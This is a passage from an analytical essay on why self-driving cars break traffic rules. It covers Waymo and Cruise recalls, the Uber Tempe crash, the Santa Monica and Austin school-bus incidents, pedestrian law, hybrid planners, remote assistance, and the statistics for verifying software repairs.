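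An engineer could now write a rule against passing a police car with its lights on, but that rule would also stop the autonomous car from passing an officer who is pulling another driver over onto the shoulder. The rule would have to distinguish a police car weaving across the lanes from one moving to the side, and it still would not cover other improvised manoeuvres.

### An officer hidden by traffic

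The second recall of 19 November followed a crash on 8 May. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* gives the fullest account. Police were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and a Waymo stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction appeared clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstacle.

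Temporal logic shows how a rule can lose a command in this way. An engineer might write:

G(stop signal detected ⇒ stationary)

The car must be stationary whenever it detects the signal. When a lorry hides the officer, the left-hand side becomes false, so the car may move without violating the rule. The command that the officer actually gave lasts longer:

G(stop signal detected ⇒ (stationary U released))

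The operator U means "until". After detecting the signal even once, the car must stay where it is until someone releases it, even if the officer goes out of view.

Under this version, the car waits forever if the officer leaves without waving it on. The engineer therefore needs another condition that ends the command, such as evidence that the officer has left and that the traffic lights are working again. However, for several seconds the car cannot distinguish an officer who has left from one who is standing behind a bus.

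TecnoAndroid concludes that the car kept no memory of the gesture. The events are also consistent with a system that remembered the signal but treated an apparently clear junction as permission to go. The junction was not clear, so the crash also involved a separate error. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, six months after the crash.

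### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo without passengers reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Perception had apparently worked, and slowing down suggests the software had some response to floods, but it was the wrong one.

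A self-driving car has to drive through some water, because one that stopped at every puddle would be useless in the rain. Cameras and laser scanners detect the water's surface much more easily than its depth, so five centimetres may look much the same as fifty. Slowing down is a sensible compromise if the water is probably shallow, but it does not help if the road is impassable. The planner needs a limit on the acceptable chance of deep water, much like the risk tolerances in a rulebook. Waymo's cars apparently took too much of this risk on faster roads.

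The flood, and possibly the May intrusions, therefore belong to another category, in which the car recognises the situation but responds wrongly or sets the wrong priority. The recall over stopped school buses may belong there too, since NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features to avoid holding up priority vehicles. New rules or better sensors alone would not correct such a fault.

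### Which part of the software failed

These cases do not show whether hand-written rules or learned models are better. Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field empty in both the construction-zone and the flood recall filings, and the descriptions elsewhere on the form cover what the car did. "Failing to recognize the construction zone" could mean that a neural network missed the cones, that a map was out of date, or that a hand-written test required more cones than the crew had put out. Wrong priorities could come from a ranking an engineer wrote or from a model trained on too few closures.

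The remedies also don't show whether hand-written rules or learned models were changed. Waymo's updated software will "more appropriately prioritize construction zones", but the company could have achieved this by changing a constant or retraining a network.

Advocates of explicit rules and advocates of learning can both interpret the record to support their view. An advocate of rules can argue that a final check against crossing a line of cones would have stopped the cars in May and November, but that is true only if perception had reported the cones as a line. An advocate of learning can reply that no engineer would have listed the traffic break, whereas recordings of Californian drivers show them staying behind the patrol car. But by the same reasoning, a car trained on enough driving would avoid construction zones, and nobody outside Waymo knows how much of its planner is learned. Internal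 logs of what the software detected and planned, like those NHTSA has requested from Tesla, would be much better evidence than a recall notice.

### Crashing rarely and still breaking rules

Scripps News reports that, according to Waymo's data, its vehicles have 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or worse than human drivers do. In the statement announcing the school-bus recall, quoted in Good Morning America's *Waymo to issue voluntary software recall after close calls*, chief safety officer Mauricio Peña said Waymo had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Both figures come from the company and depend on which human drivers it chose for comparison. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* offers some outside support. It found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling,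 although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

The injury figures can be consistent with the recalls because most violations do not end in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven closed-lane incidents of October and November, but this is weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. If each intrusion had a one-in-ten chance of causing a collision, there would still be about a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) of seeing no collisions in eleven intrusions.

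Violations that are rare per trip can still be frequent across a fleet. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, or nearly three million in the forty days from 1 October to 9 November. Closed-lane incidents in that period occurred about once every 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, because many trips don't use a freeway.

A robotaxi fleet can have a low average crash rate and still be a serious danger in particular places. Suppose human drivers would have 20 serious crashes over some distance and the fleet has one, which is 95% fewer. If the fleet also enters 100 closed lanes over that distance, each time with a 1% chance of a serious crash, the expected total rises from one to two, still 90% below the human figure. Road workers would have good reason to want the robotaxis off the freeway, even though passengers would have good reason to prefer them to human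 drivers.

In June, CNN counted hundreds of cases in which robotaxis allegedly ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic or made other dangerous manoeuvres. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of its rides are uneventful. Judging whether robotaxis break the rules more often than human drivers would also require the number of miles driven and a similar count for human drivers.

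Unlike most human errors, a software fault affects a whole fleet. In December 2023 a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup that a truck was towing "across a center turn lane and a traffic lane", and then another Waymo hit the same pickup, according to Tech Brew's *AV sector hits latest speed bump with Waymo incident in Phoenix* (2024). Two cars that run the same program are likely to fail in the same situation, even one that Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) fairly calls "a rare scenario". The seven cars that entered the construction lanes on 18 May are a larger example.

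### Narrowing the operational design domain

The quickest defence is to narrow the operational design domain so that cars avoid situations they handle badly. A company can do this without having found the fault. On the day of the April flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. In response to the closed lanes in November, it stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a remedy.

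Restricting where a car may drive works best when a map can represent the restriction. A map can mark freeways in advance, but a road can flood during a trip. CBS News reports that in May, after the new flood restrictions, Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. People can also direct a car outside its permitted area. Hogan asks what happens if a police diversion leads a robotaxi onto a highway where it may not drive. The car would have to violate either the officer's instructions or its own restriction.

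Narrowing the operating domain also excludes only the places where engineers know there is a problem. Cars kept off freeways no longer enter closed freeway lanes, but they can still encounter roadworks and police officers on city streets.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

A more general defence is to have the car detect when a scene differs from those its developers prepared it for. One method trains several neural networks on the same task from different random starting points. Their outputs tend to match on scenes that resemble the training data and to differ on others. Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell showed in 2017 that differences between the outputs of such an ensemble are a useful sign of unfamiliar input.

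Suppose five networks predict how far to the side a patrol car will be in three seconds. When the car is driving normally, they predict 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.1 metres, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 metres. When it weaves across the road, they predict −3, 2, 0, 4 and −1 metres, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 metres. A monitor that flags standard deviations above 1 metre would flag the second case, and the planner could then slow down and avoid overtaking.

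False alarms limit what such a monitor can do. If one scene in 100,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95% of those scenes and 1% of ordinary ones, then in a million scenes it raises about 10 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. A car that stopped at every alarm would make about a thousand unnecessary stops for each justified one. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more unfamiliar scenes. A mild response such as slowing down is easier to justify, because it does little harm when the alarm is false.

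The networks in an ensemble can also all make the same wrong prediction. A pickup and a tow truck are both familiar objects, and every network might predict that a towed pickup will travel in the direction it is facing, even though the truck is pulling it another way. Detecting unfamiliarity would not have helped in the April flood either, because the car had already detected the danger.

### Asking a person for help

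When the software has low confidence in its planned action, it can send camera images to a remote assistant, a person who answers a question or suggests a route. Waymo's June remedy enabled more of this help for cars that enter freeway construction zones. However, if the answer takes ten seconds to arrive, a car moving at 25 metres per second will have travelled 250 metres. Unless staff are watching for trouble, the software must also detect that it needs help, and it will not do so if it has not recognised a closure.

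Remote assistance is also least available when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The software had a rule for dark signals, but its designers had not allowed for thousands of them on the same day.

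An example with invented figures shows how sudden the change can be. Eight assistants who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 960 requests an hour. If 1,000 cars each ask once every two hours, the assistants receive 500 requests an hour and are idle almost half the time. If an outage raises the rate to four requests an hour for each moving car, the queue grows until only 240 cars are moving, since together they make the 960 requests an hour that the assistants can answer, and the other 760 are waiting, some of them in the middle of junctions.

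More staff would help, but a company would have to pay them to wait for rare emergencies. It could instead let the cars proceed without confirmation during a known outage, but it would then have to accept more of the errors that confirmation is meant to catch.

### When the fallback does the harm

If no help arrives, the car's last resort is a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. The fallback manoeuvre can itself injure someone, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

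Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and published both in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is often sensible after a side impact because it clears the lane and protects the passengers from a second collision. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not classify or track her. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

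Cruise's recall filing, which covered 950 vehicles, describes a system that could pull over when it should have stayed still. The car was capable of staying still, but it failed to recognize the kind of crash and used the fallback for a different one. The selection of that fallback depended on the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian.

Cruise estimated in the filing that, without the update, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few people drive even one million miles in a lifetime, but a fleet making half a million trips a week, at an assumed five miles each, would cover 2.5 million miles a week and could expect such a crash every 4 to 40 weeks.

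A safer rule on city streets would be to stay still after any collision until a person has checked around and under the car. The car would sometimes block a lane after a minor collision, such as hitting a dustbin, but this is a small drawback. On an unlit freeway, the same rule could leave passengers in the path of fast traffic, so pulling over might be better if the car could establish that nobody was underneath it.

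## What the rules leave open about pedestrians

Traffic codes specify only some of a driver's duties toward pedestrians. Drivers judge for themselves whether a person at the kerb means to cross, how much allowance to make for people who cross unlawfully, and how slowly to pass a place that could hide a child. The developers of an automated car have to make these judgments in advance.

### Two crossing laws

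In Britain, a driver must give way at a zebra crossing once a pedestrian has moved onto it. In California, section 21950 of the Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield to pedestrians crossing within a marked crosswalk, or within an unmarked one at an intersection. An unmarked crosswalk is roughly the strip of road where the pavement would continue across the intersection. It has no paint for a camera to detect, so the car must locate it from a map or infer it from the kerbs.

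Neither of these duties covers a person who is still standing at the kerb and may or may not mean to cross. A planner can treat that intention as a probability. Suppose 30% of the people who stand near a certain crossing mean to use it. Of those, 80% look towards the traffic, and so do 20% of the others. If a woman there looks towards the car, the probability that she means to cross is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

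Most drivers would slow down at 63%, and few would at 2%. Neither law specifies where between these values the duty to slow begins, so the developer has to choose a threshold.

Britain and California differ more over pedestrians who cross away from crossings. British law lets pedestrians cross most roads wherever they like, but not motorways. Section 21954 of the California code requires people outside a crosswalk to yield to any vehicle near enough to be "an immediate hazard", but drivers must still exercise "due care" towards them. The section does not specify how much care a driver owes a pedestrian who should have yielded.

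Even "immediate hazard" depends on who is driving. At 30 mph, a car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops within 17 metres. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond needs 33 metres with the same brakes. A pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead arguably creates an immediate hazard to herself if the human driver is approaching, but not if the faster-responding car is, and she probably cannot tell which one is coming.

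### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists her death among collisions in which driverless cars were at fault. But in 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the inattention of the safety operator, who had been looking at her phone. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor safety procedures and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

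The NTSB found that Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks. But the software also never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a rule about jaywalkers would not have applied to her. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each switch it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road.

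The software recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before it happened. A third design choice then delayed emergency action by one second. Uber had programmed this delay to keep false alarms from causing sudden stops.

The car had ample room to stop when it first detected her. At about 44 mph it covers some 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and with the response time and braking assumed above it could have stopped within 34 metres. A planner that slowed for any object moving towards its path would have been enough, even without identifying her or working out whether she had the right of way, although it would also slow for many things that turn out to be harmless. Uber later changed the software to account for the possibility that pedestrians might cross anywhere.

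### How fast to pass a parked car

Herzberg was in the open, but a car cannot detect a child behind a parked van until the last moment, so the only precaution is to be going slowly already. The Highway Code warns that children may step out unexpectedly and advises a speed suitable for the conditions, and California's basic speed law is no more exact. Engineers can calculate a specific speed from either rule if they assume how close to the car a child might appear.

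The distance a car needs to stop is

*vt* + *v*²/2*b*

where *v* is its speed, *t* its response time and *b* its braking. Suppose the child appears in the car's path 5 metres ahead, the response time is 0.3 seconds and the braking is 7 m/s². Setting the formula equal to 5 metres gives *v* = 6.5 m/s, or about 23 km/h. Above that speed the car hits the child, whatever the posted limit.

| Speed when the child appears | Distance covered before braking | Speed on impact |
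|---|---|---|
| 23 km/h (14 mph) | 1.9 m | stops in time |
| 32 km/h (20 mph) | 2.7 m | 25 km/h |
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 3.4 m | 36 km/h |
| 48 km/h (30 mph) | 4.0 m | 46 km/h |

At 30 mph (48 km/h), braking makes little difference because the car travels most of the 5 metres before the brakes come on. A human driver with a one-second response time would have to drive no faster than 14 km/h to stop in time.

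No one drives at 14 km/h past every parked car. An automated car that kept to 23 km/h would take 77 seconds to cover 500 metres of a street lined with parked cars, compared with 37 seconds at 30 mph. Developers who find that too slow have to accept some risk or work out where a child is likely to appear. School hours, a ball in the road and feet visible under a van are all reasons to slow down. The car can also pass further from the parked cars. A child running at 3 m/s takes a third of a second to cover one metre, so one more metre of distance gives the car extra time slightly longer than its response time.

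### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo with no one inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were queuing at a stop sign at about 8:30 a.m. The girl got out of the last car and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before. The girl reported minor injuries.

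Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It adds that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account gives no impact speed, so both figures come from Waymo alone. If they are right, the difference is important, because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

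Waymo did not name the model. It may be the one Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues described in 2022 in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. That model represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger. In simulations of 16 conflicts based on real fatal crashes, it avoided a collision in 10 and Waymo's software did so in 12. But the simulated driver "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the automated car, including its speed. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that they use the model to test only whether a collision is avoided once a conflict has begun, and not whether the conflict could have been avoided, for instance by slowing where the view is blocked.

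If that model produced the 14 mph figure, the comparison shows that Waymo's car braked better than an attentive human also driving at 17 mph. It doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going slower beside a queue of cars outside a school.

By a rough calculation, if the Waymo had still been going 15 mph instead of 17 when it began to brake, it would have stopped before it reached the girl, provided she appeared at the same distance and the car responded and braked in the same way. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance over which it brakes. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduced the square of the Waymo's speed by 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of only 15² = 225.

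The same method applies to Waymo's hypothetical human driver, whose braking reduces the square of the speed by 17² − 14² = 93. With the same reactions but an approach speed of 11 mph, this driver would have hit the girl at √(121 − 93), or about 5 mph at most. Driving 6 mph slower would have made up for braking later than the Waymo car did. Measuring how fast local drivers pass that queue on a school morning would show whether careful drivers travel at 11 mph or 17 mph there.

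In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model based on research by Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The company calls the model a "careful, competent human driver benchmark for collision avoidance". Britain's legal standard of the careful and competent driver goes beyond collision avoidance to cover how someone drives before anything has gone wrong.

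Federal investigators are examining the car's earlier speed. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covers whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The agency is also examining whether the car obeyed speed limits, which could show how fast it drove inside the 15 mph zone. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by early September. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times on 9 November, mentioned the NHTSA investigation but did not report an outcome.

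### A car that always gives way

Caution has a cost of its own if pedestrians learn to count on it. Adam Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which each side would rather go first but neither wants a collision. A simplified version looks like this:

| | Car drives on | Car gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | Collision | Car loses time |
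| **Pedestrian waits** | Pedestrian loses time | Both lose time |

A pedestrian has reason to wait for a human driver, who may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. But if a car is certain to give way, stepping out always saves the pedestrian time. Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians could then cross with impunity, which might make city centres more pleasant to walk in but would slow automated cars so much that fewer people would want them.

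The delay can grow very quickly. Suppose people arrive at a crossing at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and each takes *T* seconds to cross. If a car arrives just as someone steps out and waits until the road is empty, its average wait is

(*e*<sup>λ*T*</sup> − 1)/λ

With a crossing time of 5 seconds, the car's average wait is about 9 seconds if one pedestrian arrives every five seconds, and two and a half minutes if one arrives every second. At two per second, as outside a busy station, it is three hours.

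Human drivers escape this by edging forward until somebody hesitates. An automated car could do the same at walking pace, but edging works only if pedestrians think the car might not stop, and a developer would have trouble defending a car that kept going. Edging toward people already on a zebra crossing would also be hard to reconcile with the duty to give way. Autoware's time limit doesn't help, since it applies to pedestrians who stand still. Traffic lights solve the problem by giving the car a turn to go without having to intimidate pedestrians.

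The game also assumes that pedestrians are sure the car has detected them and will stop. After Santa Monica, a sensible parent would not teach a child to rely on that, because even a car that brakes at once cannot stop in time if someone steps out too close to it. Many pedestrians will probably keep waiting for gaps out of habit or politeness. The game is better evidence for the direction in which pedestrians' behaviour will change than for the size of the change.

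### Planning with an uncertain pedestrian

A planner has to judge how likely each person near the road is to step out, because it will hardly move if it assumes they all will and will hit someone if it assumes none will. *HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) tries to weigh these possibilities and keep updating them. It treats driving as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to describe decisions when part of the situation is hidden. In this case, the car knows the positions of the pedestrians in view but not their speeds or where they are heading.

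HyPlan divides the work between several components:

1. A neural network predicts the paths of the other road users.
2. A conventional search algorithm finds a short, safe path for the car, which determines the steering.
3. A POMDP planner chooses whether to accelerate, hold speed or slow down. It simulates sequences of these actions, along with what the car might observe after each.
4. A network trained by reinforcement learning estimates how well the drive will go from each simulated situation, and how confident that estimate is.

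The last component saves time. Three choices at each of ten steps make 59,049 sequences, even before the planner considers what pedestrians might do. The planner keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each situation and stops searching when the two are close. In HyPlan, the learned estimate *U* is the optimistic value, and the network's confidence φ, between 0 and 1, pulls the pessimistic value *L* towards it:

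remaining gap = (1 − φ)(*U* − *L*)

If *U* is 800 and *L* is −200 (invented figures), a confidence of 0.5 leaves a gap of 500, and the planner searches further. A confidence of 0.95 leaves a gap of 50, so the planner may stop. A network that is confident but wrong is dangerous, so Pfaffmann and colleagues correct its estimates using the errors it made on a separate set of scenes. Without this correction, the planner ran fastest but drove least safely of all the variants they tried.

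HyPlan was tested in a simulator on scenes modelled on German pedestrian accidents, some with the pedestrian hidden behind a parked car. Half of the roughly 23,000 scenes were reserved for testing.

| Planner | Type | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavPPO | Learned | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |
| IS-DESPOTp | Explicit planning | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
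| LEADER | Hybrid | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.7 s | 267 ms |
| HyLEAR | Hybrid | 13.8% | 14.2% | 15.2 s | 41 ms |
| HyPlan | Hybrid | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |

HyPlan had the fewest crashes and near misses. Its crash rate was only 0.3 percentage points lower than LEADER's, which could be chance, but the gap in near misses is much too large to be chance. It was also the slowest to reach the goal, taking 57% longer than NavPPO, so part of its safety comes from caution. Its execution time alone would take more than half of the 0.3-second response assumed for the hidden child.

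Because the researchers chose the scenes for being dangerous, a crash in one scene out of eight is a poor guide to the crash rate on ordinary roads. However, the simulation has no sensor errors, and the planner assumes that people walk in a straight line to their destination, which a child who stops halfway and runs back would not do.

Gupta and Klusch's *HyLEAR*, an earlier system from the same research group, reverses the arrangement. A POMDP planner guides a learned model during training, and the model then chooses the car's speed by itself, which is why the system runs so much faster. The path comes from a rulebook with four rules, ranked in this order: stay off the pavement, minimise risk, change lanes as little as possible and take the shortest path.

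The first rule has an exception for emergencies: if every path on the road exceeds a risk threshold, the car may take one along a clear pavement. In one group of scenes, a pedestrian crossed too close for the car to brake in time while another car approached in the opposite lane. HyLEAR steered onto the pavement and crashed much less often than the other planners, which stayed on the road. Where parked cars blocked a lane, all the planners used the pavement, but only HyLEAR returned to the road afterwards, while the purely learned planners kept driving partly on the pavement to the end.

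Across all the scenes in that study, HyLEAR was not clearly safer than HyLEAP, an older hybrid. It crashed in 19.9% of scenes, compared with 19.3% for HyLEAP, and had more near misses. Gupta and Klusch rank HyLEAR higher because it stayed within their limits for crashes and near misses in five types of scene, while HyLEAP did so in four.

The Highway Code also allows driving on the pavement in an emergency, so the manoeuvre is not absurd. But HyLEAR compares its threshold with the risk a passenger would perceive, and it treats the pavement as clear if the car detects nobody there. A hedge or bus shelter can hide a child just as a parked van can, and a child on the pavement has no reason to look out for a car.

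## Learning from mistakes

An automated taxi that illegally passes a stopped school bus will keep making that mistake until its developer changes the software, and the change then reaches every car that receives the update. After months of such violations in Austin, Texas, a school police official told The Texas Tribune (2026), "The Waymos were not learning," and said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket. Whether a fleet improves depends on how well its developer finds the cause of a violation, fixes it and checks the fix.

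### The repair cycle

Traffic violations are harder to detect than crashes. A car's sensors register a collision, but if the software wrongly classified a manoeuvre as lawful, its log will contain nothing unusual. The developer therefore needs an independent check, such as a temporal-logic monitor run over recorded drives, or reports from outside the company. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. These cameras help explain why Waymo's violations there are so well documented.

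Engineers can then look for the cause by replaying the scene in simulation and correcting one part of the software at a time.

| Cause | What the replay shows | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The car obeys once engineers supply the true objects and signals | Better sensors or more training images |
| Prediction | The car obeys once engineers supply what the other road users really did | A new prediction method or more training |
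| Missing rule | The car still offends, and no rule covers the scene | A new rule |
| Wrong priority | A rule applied, but another one outranked it | A new ranking |
| Training data | A learned planner prefers the offence, which its examples contain or fail to discourage | Different examples or a different reward |

This works only if the car recorded what each part of the software was doing. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for video of each school-bus incident, synchronised with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. With those records, an outside investigator could rule out some of the causes in the table.

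After changing the software, engineers need a closed-loop simulation to replay the original scene, because the repaired car should stop where the old one drove on. They also vary the scene. Five road layouts, four directions of approach, six kinds of light and weather and ten timings for the children give 1,200 versions of one school-bus stop. Finally, they rerun scenes that the car used to handle correctly to check whether the repair has broken anything.

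Developers usually release an update to part of the fleet first, so that a bad one affects few cars, and then check whether the violations stop. This check matters because a repair can pass every simulated test and still fail on the road. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again three days after an update meant to keep them out.

### A new rule or more training

Writing a rule is usually the quicker fix. An engineer can add "stay stationary until the bus retracts its stop arm" in a day, and a reviewer can read it. The rule is narrow, though, and doesn't cover a bus driver who holds up a hand because the stop arm is broken.

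Retraining may cover that case too, if the model learns from many examples that children tend to cross in front of stopped buses. Fine-tuning PlanT-2 to obey traffic signs also worked on maps it had not trained on. But retraining changes parameters that the model also uses in other scenes, so it may make the model drive worse there. Suppose a retrained planner handles 90 of the 100 scenes in which the old one failed, but fails in one in a thousand of the 200,000 scenes that the old one handled well. It now fails in 210 scenes instead of 100. Developers reduce this risk by mixing old examples with the new ones, but they can check for new failures only in scenes they have kept.

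A hand-written rule can also cause trouble elsewhere, because its effect depends on the input it gets from the rest of the software. A rule that has not changed for years may begin to misfire when another team improves the predictions it relies on. Waymo's school-bus defect began this way.

### The school buses in Austin and Atlanta

Nobody in the dispute has argued that the cars were entitled to pass stopped school buses. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that every American state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane road without a median. States differ on wider roads, but Texas law also requires drivers in both directions to stop on the undivided four-lane street in the best-documented Austin case.

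Waymo explained in its recall report to NHTSA that its software includes features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had caused no known problems of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path, while the bus was stationary with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

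Waymo dates the first known event of this kind to 22 September. That day, a Waymo in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the stopped bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the car driving near students who were getting off, then passing the extended stop arm on the other side. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers found the fault that month, after noticing that their cars were passing buses more often, and on 30 October the company decided to issue a repair before its next regular release. It installed the repair across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus.

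Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter the district's lawyers sent to Waymo on 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. In one of these, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but the district could not have known this from Waymo's letter.

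The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had a better fix. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The restriction would have narrowed the operational design domain, as Waymo itself did for flooded roads while it worked on a remedy. It would have suspended service for more than eight hours each school day, but it would also have protected children at bus stops whatever the cause of the violations, and no software change could guarantee that at the time.

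Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall changed nothing in the cars because all of them had received the software update by 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had already made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

In early December the district also lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. On 19 December a Waymo slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it to reach a bus, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. By mid-January the Austin count was 24 and Atlanta's schools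 had recorded nine.

### More than one cause

The incident of 12 January 2026 shows why the November repair could not have been enough. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo that encountered a bus loading students on the other side of an Austin street. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

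The software evidently had a rule about school buses in this case and did not rank another vehicle's convenience above it. It was unsure of a fact, and a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. Changing the software's priorities would therefore have made no difference. The fix should be to train assistants better, give them better images, or limit what their answers can permit, for instance by requiring a second assistant to confirm before the car moves.

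Other evidence also suggests more than one cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the Atlanta incidents began in May, so a fault that first appeared with an August release cannot have caused the earliest ones. In its recall report, Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the defect, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, while the two districts had recorded about 25 violations by 20 November. This gap may mean little, because not every violation leads to a citation.

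On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, by which time every car had the update. This is evidence against the remedy, but it is weaker than it seems, because the defect was widespread for only about two months before the update, while the period after it lasted almost a year and the number of trips probably grew. The rate of incidents per encounter could therefore have fallen substantially even though most incidents happened after the update. NHTSA does not say how many incidents there were, and it is also investigating what caused the later ones.

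According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB had added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation. If Waymo's claim is accurate, something did improve after that. This doesn't show that the November 2025 update was adequate, because Waymo may have changed the software again, or the instructions to its remote assistants.

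### How many encounters it takes to verify a repair

Suppose that a regulator wants 95% confidence that a repaired car passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses. If the true rate were exactly *p* = 1/1,000, the chance of *n* encounters without a violation would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The regulator needs *n* large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

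So it takes about 3,000 encounters without a single violation. For any small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*p*. If violations do occur during the trial, the number rises:

| Violations during the trial | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
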